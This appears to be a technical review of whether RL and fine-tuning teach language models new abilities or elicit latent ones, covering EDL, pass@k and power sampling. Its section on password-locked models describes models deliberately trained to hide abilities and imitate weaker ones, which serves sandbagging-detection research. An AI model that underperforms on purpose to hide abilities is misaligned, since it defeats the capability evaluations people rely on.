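On GSM8K, the three pretrained-only models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones improved the score little further. In a detailed comparison on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3, prompts worked best among the shortest programs, small sets of training examples among mid-length ones, and LoRA adapters only among the longest.

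Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not try an adapter as small as TinyLoRA or train one with rewards. The lengths they report also include the script that runs the model, so their 4,358 bits are not directly comparable with TinyLoRA's 208 bits. But a prompt or a few examples may achieve much of what a tiny adapter does, and testing all three on the same model would show how much.

Whether training counts as teaching or elicitation also depends on the target score. The pretrained-only SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only when the program was about 6.2 gigabytes long, roughly the size of the whole model. A modest score took little information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled place to draw a line between these scores, so they report the whole curve of score against program length.

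After further training by its developers, SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. That training had included GSM8K's training problems, which may partly explain the change. A short program shows that the model under test needs little added information to use an ability, but not which stage of training produced the ability.

All these lengths are upper limits, because no method can guarantee finding the shortest program. So a short program proves that little information was missing, but a long one may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one.

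### Counting the bits that a model absorbs

The length of an update shows how much information it could contain, but not how much the model learned from its data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of that learning. The team, which includes researchers at the AI company Anthropic, designed it specifically to separate elicitation from teaching.

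The method relies on prequential coding, which Donoway and colleagues explain with two people. Alice has a set of questions with their correct labels, and Bob has only the questions. Both have the same untrained model and have agreed on how to train it. Alice wants Bob to end up with her trained model, but instead of sending him its weights, she sends him the labels:

1. Alice encodes the first label using the model's predictions. A label to which the model gives a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a label with a probability of one quarter costs 2.
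2. Bob decodes the label with his identical copy of the model.
3. Both train their copies on that example, which leaves the copies identical.
4. They repeat this for the remaining labels, which usually become cheaper as the model improves.

The total cost is the sum of the model's losses on examples it has not yet trained on. Further passes through the data cost nothing, because Bob already has the labels. Some of these bits taught the model something it can use on new questions, and others were unpredictable detail that even the finished model could not have guessed. Subtracting the second part leaves the excess description length, or EDL:

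$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the label $y_i$ of question $x_i$ after training on the previous $i-1$ examples. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples from the same source.

Suppose two models each train on 100 labels, and both start with a loss of 2 bits per label and finish with a loss of 0.5. The first model's loss falls to 0.5 after 5 examples, so its total loss during training is 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.5 = 57.5 bits. The finished model's total loss on 100 new labels would be 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits, which gives an EDL of 7.5 bits. The second model's loss stays at 2 bits for 80 examples before it falls to 0.5. Its total loss during training is 80 × 2 + 20 × 0.5 = 170 bits, and its EDL is 120 bits. The two models would score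 the same on tests before and after training, but the second needed sixteen times as much information to make the same improvement.

The second model might also have trained with too low a learning rate. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that EDL depends on the training algorithm and advise keeping the algorithm fixed in comparisons. This seriously limits comparisons between models or adapters whose best learning rates differ.

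It is also uncertain how closely EDL matches the information in the trained weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a variant of EDL is an upper limit on the description length of the trained parameters. This variant subtracts the finished model's loss on the training labels instead of its loss on new examples. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a similar calculation on the training loss and describes it as a useful starting point for a crude estimate.

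EDL measures only learning that helps on new examples. If the labels are random, EDL should be about zero however thoroughly the model memorises them. This makes EDL useful for measuring general skills, but it can miss facts the model has learned. A model could learn all 1,000 codes in the earlier example and still have an EDL near zero if the test covered other people.

### How should the two kinds of learning look?

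Donoway and colleagues predict that in elicitation, EDL per example falls from the start as the dataset grows, because the first few examples are the most useful. In teaching, it rises at first, because early examples help little until the model has learned enough of the task's parts to perform it. They also predict that total EDL, relative to the improvement in performance, is small in elicitation and large in teaching. They illustrate these predictions with simple mathematical models.

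**Choosing between known methods.** In a case called hypothesis collapse, a model has several possible rules for a task but no information about which one applies. If eight rules are equally likely and each gives a different answer to the same question, one labelled example of that question identifies the right rule. The label provides only 3 bits of information, but the model can then answer every question, so a few bits could unlock a broad ability.

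Donoway and colleagues also argue that a yes-or-no label can provide many bits about the underlying rule. This is possible for a surprising label but not on average. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes", seeing "yes" identifies it and provides 3 bits. But "yes" comes up only one time in eight, and "no" provides just 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits. Their claim that the average can exceed the information in the label itself contradicts a basic limit in information theory, the same one that restricts a right-or-wrong reward to one bit per answer. This error doesn't affect the formula for EDL.

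Suppose a task involves 100 separate concepts, each training example covers one at random, and knowing a concept saves 1 bit whenever it comes up. Under their approximation, EDL per example is about 0.05 bits with 10 examples, peaks at 0.30 with about 180, and falls to 0.10 with 1,000. The early rise is the predicted sign of teaching. It occurs because a small dataset leaves out most of the concepts, and each new one the model learns helps it predict future examples.

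**Learning the format.** A task may require both a new ability and a particular way of writing the answer. The model usually learns the format within a few examples, and EDL per example then falls because further examples of the format are redundant. EDL per example rises again only when the ability begins to develop, so a researcher who stopped the experiment before then would mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of each label that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

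EDL can also be misleading when a skill is rarely needed. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of questions improves the average loss by only 0.01 bits, so training could teach a model something important about a few cases while barely changing its EDL. Donoway and colleagues stress that these examples illustrate one effect at a time and do not describe how neural networks learn.

### Testing the predictions

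*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026), the experimental companion to that work, reports tests on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models included Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion. When a model already had an ability, a single example was sometimes enough to bring it to a large part of its best performance. When a model had to be taught the ability, reaching a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

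The most informative experiment changed what a model knew before the measurement. In one case, the researchers taught a model to multiply using operator notation before training it on the target task. Without this preparation, the target task showed the predicted pattern of teaching, but with it, the task showed the pattern of elicitation and needed about 10 to 100 times less information. Because the researchers had added the ability themselves, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between tasks that seem familiar or unfamiliar to a model. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as expected.

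Donoway and colleagues also measured when an adapter starts to perform much worse than full fine-tuning. This happened at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit in teaching. Tan and colleagues found that adapters can store 2 to 3 bits per parameter, so the teaching threshold is roughly where an adapter would be expected to run out of storage. The elicitation threshold is at least 20 times lower than that capacity, so lack of storage can't explain it. A small adapter may be unable to make the right kind of change, but Donoway and colleagues leave the explanation open.

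If the elicitation threshold held for extremely small adapters, an adapter with 13 parameters would fall behind after absorbing about 1 bit. That would fit its poor results with SFT, but there is no comparable EDL figure for its success with reinforcement learning.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how much of the gap between a pretrained-only model and a fully fine-tuned one closes when only a few randomly chosen parameters are trained and the rest are frozen. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across different tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

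These results make the gain from 13 parameters less exceptional. They also suggest that recovering part of the gap doesn't require a carefully designed adapter. However, "up to half" describes the best cases, and the first half of the gap may be easier to recover than the second because it includes learning how to answer. The curve alone doesn't prove that the models already had the abilities. Proving that would require tasks where we know independently whether a model has the ability, as in the multiplication experiment.

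### Does the measure work for rewards?

EDL can't yet show whether the gains from reinforcement learning are elicitation, because its formula needs a correct label for every example and RLVR provides only a score. The model's answers also change during training, so Alice has no fixed set of labels to send. Donoway and colleagues analyze only supervised fine-tuning and say that extending EDL to reinforcement learning would require further work. No one seems to have published such an extension.

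The closest substitute counts the bits in the finished update, which is the basis of the guarantees in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. If an update can take only a limited number of forms, training has few opportunities to pick one that does well on the training problems by chance. With many sampled answers to each training problem, the accuracy on new problems is, with high probability, at least the accuracy on the training problems minus

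$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $C$ is the length of the update in bits, $m$ is the number of training problems and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and a 5% chance of failure, the penalty is about 10 percentage points. A model that solved 91% of its training problems would be guaranteed to solve at least about 81% of new ones from the same source. For a rank-1 adapter with 3 million 16-bit parameters, the penalty would be far more than 100 points.

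The experiments first used reinforcement learning to train a rank-64 LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5-4B, covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. A TinyLoRA adapter then learned to imitate the resulting model token by token, using answers that the TinyLoRA model had written itself. It kept 84% to 97% of the larger adapter's accuracy. Training TinyLoRA directly with rewards gave guarantees that were 15% lower on average. A good small update may therefore exist even when reinforcement learning has trouble finding it, as Kulkarni and colleagues also found with two and four parameters.

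In all four areas, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy. The guarantee rules out memorising the training problems as the explanation for the improvement. It doesn't show that training gave the model new capabilities, which is what the researchers conclude, because a model that had only become more reliable at something it could already do would pass the same test.

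### Models with a known hidden ability

To test elicitation methods, Greenblatt and colleagues created models with known hidden abilities. They trained each of these password-locked models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. The main tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters.

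SFT on good examples worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, although performance on the code-explanation task stayed well below the level reached with the password. MMLU needed a few hundred examples. The difference makes sense because the letter of a correct option carries at most 2 bits of information, while a written solution can carry hundreds. The number of examples is therefore a poor way to compare how much information different tasks need.

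Training on examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, often even when each area had its own password. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on solutions from Llama-7B, a weaker model, surpassed it but often remained well below their hidden level, and adding more of these solutions did not close the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models with rewards alone. In each of the 50 rounds of their simplest method, the model answered 640 problems and then trained on 64 of its best answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and explaining errors, but much less in mathematics. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so weak at mathematics that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward. When the locked model produced random tokens instead,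 reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

The ability was present in all of these cases, and the password would have revealed it immediately. So when reinforcement learning fails to improve a model, the model may still have the ability but never show it during sampling.

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden abilities, because their creators had recently trained them to do the task well. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch to apply simple functions in sequence. Models locked throughout training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, but unlocking still worked.

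These experiments show that a few examples can be enough when an ability is present. The examples test also requires that a few examples are never enough when the ability is absent, which these experiments don't show. The multiplication experiment in *Bits That Count* comes closer to showing this, because it measured the same task with and without the earlier teaching.

*The Elicitation Game* used a technique called circuit-breaking to make the hidden abilities harder to reach. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still revealed the hidden performance, but so-called activation steering did not, even though it changes the model's internal state while it runs. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked. Someone who relied on prompts would have concluded that the model couldn't program, so even a good prompt's failure is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

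### What could someone make a released model do?

The distinction matters most for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a model does badly on tests of these abilities before release, its developer needs to know whether it lacks the ability or merely fails to show it. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to elicit a hidden ability with little data and computation, while teaching a new one requires more information.

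Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to look for hidden abilities. A developer can prompt a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or fine-tune the model for a particular dangerous task. Prompting is more convenient because the same model can be used for many tests, but the password-locked experiments suggest that fine-tuning uncovers more abilities.

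How thorough the test has to be depends on what access outsiders will have. If they can only send prompts, Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possession covers most of what they could do. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them, and the developer can't take them back if someone later finds a better method. A small update is also easy to share. Finding the right 26 bytes might take a long training run, but anyone who received them could apply them to the same model with very little effort.

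To judge whether a released model is safe, we need to estimate how much effort it would take to make the model perform a dangerous task, whether or not that process counts as teaching. An ability that the model lacks may still be easy to teach if good training data is public. We also need to compare that effort with what the task would take without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues express this comparison as the difference in length between the shortest program that performs the task without the model and the shortest one that uses it. If the difference is small, releasing the weights makes the task only slightly easier. They can estimate an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that uses the model, but they have no practical way to find the shortest program that works without it.

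## Can the base model already solve what the trained model solves?

The base model can solve most of the test problems that the trained model solves, if it gets enough attempts. When both models get hundreds of attempts, the base model usually solves as many problems as the trained one, and often more. Researchers disagree about what this means, because a model that makes enough attempts also gets some problems right by luck.

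### Base models catch up with more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, as k increased. They reasoned that if reinforcement learning had taught a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both models get.

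| Area | Models before reinforcement learning | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all pretrained only | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC23 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

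Most of the trained mathematics models came from Zeng and colleagues. The base and trained versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples, and generated up to 1,024 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6.

The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two models trained with stronger recipes initially led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024, but they also lost their lead as the number of attempts grew. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern.

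Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH. The table shows results on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500 as training with GRPO continued.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
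| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the improvement in pass@1 and hardly changed pass@256. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and all six finished slightly above the base model on MATH500 at 256 attempts. The clear losses came between steps 150 and 450, when accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@1 on new Omni-MATH problems rose by only 3 points and pass@256 fell by more than 4.

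Part of the loss occurs because a trained model tends to give similar answers each time. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8 also helped somewhat. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably.

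Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained the pretrained-only Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Its pass@1 rose from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%.

### Do the trained model's solutions come from the base model?

Two models with the same pass@k could still solve different problems, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained Qwen2.5-7B solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base and trained models both solved 19, the base model alone solved four, and the trained model alone solved one.

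Yue and colleagues make the stronger claim that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. They tested this with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the tokens in a text. For two AIME problems, they took 16 answers from the trained model and measured their perplexity under the base model. The base model predicted these answers about as well as its own most typical answers.

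Two problems are a very small sample. Perplexity can also hide the tokens that matter most, because it averages over the whole answer. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and the base model is 1,000 times less likely than the trained model to choose each of five of them. Those five tokens raise the perplexity by only 3.5%, but they make the whole answer $10^{15}$ times less likely. This scenario is realistic, because Zhang and colleagues recovered about 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning by letting the trained model choose about 4% of the tokens.

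Yue and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with distillation, which is SFT on solutions written by a stronger model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts they tested. They conclude that distillation taught the model new ways to reason, which fits the fact that written solutions carry far more information than right-or-wrong verdicts. However, the base model may already have had the ability and used it extremely rarely, so these results can't prove that it was missing.

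### What can a large number of attempts show?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The table shows how quickly the chance of at least one correct guess grows with the number of attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (a blind guess on AIME) | 2% | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% | over 99.9% |
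| 10% | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 1,024 guesses per problem, a program that picks random numbers would solve about 19 of the 30 problems on an AIME, as many as the trained model solved. Pass@1,024 on AIME is therefore weak evidence of mathematical ability unless someone reads the solutions. This doesn't mean that the models were guessing, because language models don't guess uniformly.

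Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions. They first removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18. For each model, they then checked the problems it had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had seven such problems, and five of the six they could judge had at least one sound solution. The trained model had six, four of them with sound reasoning. On the hardest GSM8K problems, the base model had a sound solution for 24 of 25. Results on programming problems support the same conclusion, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. These checks cover few problems, but they give better evidence than the curves do that some correct solutions were within the base model's reach.

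If a model's chance of solving each problem in one attempt is $p_i$, its expected pass@k over $N$ problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, use this formula to explain why the curves cross. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in 0.1%. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

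So when the curves cross, training has made some problems harder for the model. This doesn't show that training taught it nothing, because the same run could improve one skill and damage another. If the base model only catches up, the evidence is even weaker, because any problem it has a nonzero chance of solving gets solved eventually. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would work with an astronomical number of attempts. The number of attempts needed is therefore more informative than whether the base model ever succeeds.

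Failures are hard to interpret too. If a model fails a problem 128 times in a row, we can say with 95% confidence only that its chance of solving it on any one attempt is below about 2.3%. After 1,024 failures, the limit is about 0.3%, which is still three times the chance that a blind guess is correct on AIME.

### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that base models seem to catch up with trained models because pass@k counts correct answers reached by luck. Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning (its "chain of thought") are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1 judged each solution several times, and they checked some of its verdicts by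 hand.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B, which was only pretrained, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found sound solutions. Training did not improve results on Minerva Math, which includes many physics problems.

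This result weakens Yue and colleagues' claim that the trained model's reasoning is always present in the base model, at least on hard problems. But the judge makes mistakes, and it could be stricter with the base model's untidier solutions than with the trained model's. The stricter measure also can't prove that an ability is absent, because sound reasoning that the base model produces once in 5,000 attempts would usually be missing from 1,024.

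Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though it rewards only results. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right result, $\beta$ the same chance for flawed reasoning, and $p_c$ the share of answers with correct reasoning. In a large group of answers with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantages are

$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed reasoning: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

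Suppose a quarter of the answers contain correct reasoning. Correct reasoning gives the right result 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time. The average advantage is then +1.08 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning, so training makes correct reasoning more common.

The proof assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, which Wen and colleagues admit is not always true. It also covers only the training questions and reasoning that the model already produces some of the time. It therefore explains how reinforcement learning could make sound reasoning more reliable, which is compatible with elicitation. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, sound reasoning became more common from the first steps. But once the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly every time, a substantial share of those correct answers still contained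 flawed reasoning.

A model can also improve while its written reasoning becomes less relevant to its answers. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-tuned models on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises. They cut off each model's reasoning at different points to see whether its answer depended on the reasoning. They also asked a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning, with and without the question, and counted the reasoning as sufficient if the second model gave the same answer both times.

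For Qwen2.5-3B, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient in 17. Both measures improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer directly improved accuracy about as much as training it to reason first, so the model could evidently solve these tasks without writing out any steps. In Wen and colleagues' formula, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are then nearly equal, so the reward hardly favours correct reasoning. Brief SFT on good solutions before reinforcement learning raised both measures. These results don't contradict the AIME findings, because AIME problems usually require written steps, but they show that correct answers alone don't guarantee sound reasoning.

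### Does longer training go beyond the base model?

The runs that Yue and colleagues studied may have been too short or too narrow to teach anything new. ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, raised this possibility, and its title states that such training "expands reasoning boundaries". *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, later tested the resulting models in detail.

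ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already reason. It used GRPO with several measures to keep the model trying different answers during a long run:

- separate upper and lower clipping limits, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster
- selection of questions that have both right and wrong answers in the group
- a penalty for drifting from a reference model
- regular replacement of that reference with the current model, so that the penalty does not tie the model to its starting point forever

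Wu and colleagues gave each model up to 8,192 attempts at mathematics problems and up to 2,048 attempts on most other problems. They then counted the problems solved only by the trained model and those solved only by the model before reinforcement learning. They made the same comparison for other trained models.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
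| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some changes are due to chance, because a model that solves a problem about once in 8,192 attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next. Chance should produce roughly as many gains as losses, so ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses show a real decline, while Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses could be due to chance.

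ProRL's clearest gains came on Reasoning Gym tasks, which had been part of its training. On three of them, including a harder graph-colouring task and a puzzle about transforming rows of numbers, it stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have helped the model combine steps it could already do separately. It may instead have learned to give answers in the required form, although Wu and colleagues had corrected for many formatting differences.

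On other tasks, training only made the model succeed more often. In one graph-colouring test, pass@1 rose from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both the base model and ProRL solved every problem. In a task about counting animals' legs, pass@1 rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% of the problems and ProRL 30%.

ProRL also fell behind on AIME 2024, where version 1 solved 83.3% of problems in 8,192 attempts and its base model solved 93.3%. This is weak evidence about mathematical ability, because random guessing would solve over 99.9% of the problems in that many attempts. The base model may have done better only because its answers were more varied, and a separate test found that training had made ProRL's answers to mathematics problems much less varied. The programming results are stronger evidence of a real loss. On one version of LiveCodeBench, ProRL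 solved 10 problems that its base model did not, but failed on 21 that the base model solved.

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DeepMath dataset, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning, using the DAPO recipe. On Minerva Math, the reinforcement learning model had a higher pass@1 than the SFT model, 40.8% compared with 36.0%. With 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 66.9% of the problems, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement learning model 55.2%. Across six tests, SFT matched or improved on the base model's coverage in all of them, while reinforcement learning reduced it in four and increased it on the two AIME tests. These results support the contrast that Yue and colleagues found between distillation and reinforcement learning.

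### How far can rewards take a model from its base?

Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small. Strictly speaking, the base model can therefore already produce every possible answer, and training cannot add any. For practical purposes, they count a problem as within a model's range if the model's chance of solving it exceeds some threshold.

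Theory can describe the best result of training with a penalty for drifting from the base model. If $q$ is the base model's probability for an answer, $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model gives each answer the probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If this factor is 1,000 and the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the trained model solves it half the time. Correct solutions keep their relative proportions, as in the proof by Shenfeld and colleagues.

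In this ideal case, the chance of success rises on every problem, so the formula doesn't explain the losses that Wu and colleagues measured. Real training uses the same weights for all questions and learns only from the answers it samples. Wang and colleagues argue that because training maximises the average reward, it can lower success on some problems to raise it on others.

The same sharing of weights allows a model to improve on problems it never solved during training. Wang and colleagues give the example of a problem with five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem in only 0.24% of attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time. They call this a new capability because the success rate before training was below 2.3%, and 128 failures in a row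 can only rule out rates higher than that.

Whether the capability counts as new depends on that limit. A model with a 0.24% chance of success on each attempt would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. The base model could probably already solve it by Yue and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues tested their account on synthetic algebra tasks, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues for new capability, as its title indicates.

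### Can sampling replace training?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model favour answers that it was already likely to produce, a better sampling method should achieve the same without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using a method called power sampling. It raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power $\alpha$ and samples in proportion to the result. With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

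Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with token A or B. A leads to one answer, with a probability of 0.4, and B leads to three answers, each with a probability of 0.2. With a power of 2, power sampling gives A a weight of $0.4^2=0.16$ and B a weight of $3\times0.2^2=0.12$, so it chooses A 57% of the time. Low-temperature sampling uses only the total probability of each first token. It gives A a weight of $0.4^2=0.16$ and B a weight of $0.6^2=0.36$, so it chooses A only 31% of the time, although A leads to the most likely answer.

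Calculating these weights exactly would require going through every possible answer. Karan and Du instead revise a draft repeatedly:

1. Let the model write a block of text.
2. Pick a random position and let the model rewrite everything after it.
3. Keep the new version if it is more probable. If it is less probable, keep it only some of the time.
4. Repeat this several times, then add the next block.

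If the base model generates the rewrites at temperature 1, the chance of keeping a less probable rewrite is the ratio of its probability to the current version's, raised to the power $\alpha-1$. With $\alpha=4$, a rewrite that is half as probable has a one-in-eight chance of being kept.

Power sampling uses no training data and no answer checker, but it takes much more computation per answer. Karan and Du report that on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, it nearly matches GRPO on MATH500 and sometimes exceeds it on tasks outside GRPO's training data, such as programming. With several attempts per problem, power sampling clearly outperformed GRPO because its answers remained varied. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) later made the method up to 12.6 times faster by concentrating the rewrites where the model is uncertain, and reached 75.8% on MATH500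 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results. They used Karan and Du's settings and allowed every method up to 8,192 tokens per answer. The table shows pass@1 for base models before and after GRPO.

| Test and model | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen3-4B | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
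| MATH500, Qwen3-8B | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling scored 2 to 4 points higher than ordinary sampling on MATH500, which is 18% to 27% of the gain from GRPO. It did not consistently improve results on AIME. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 MATH500 problems using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling.

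Part of the problem on AIME was that power sampling often failed to finish. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. Repeated text is very predictable, so a method that favours probable text may also favour repetition. Allowing longer responses or changing the settings might therefore improve the results. Zhang and colleagues also cite two other critiques from 2026. One found that power sampling can make the most common answer wrong more often, and the other found that picking the best of several ordinary samples achieves most of power sampling's gain.

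The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for Kulkarni and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6. A method that mainly removes unlikely text has less room to improve on that baseline than on one sampled at a temperature of 1.

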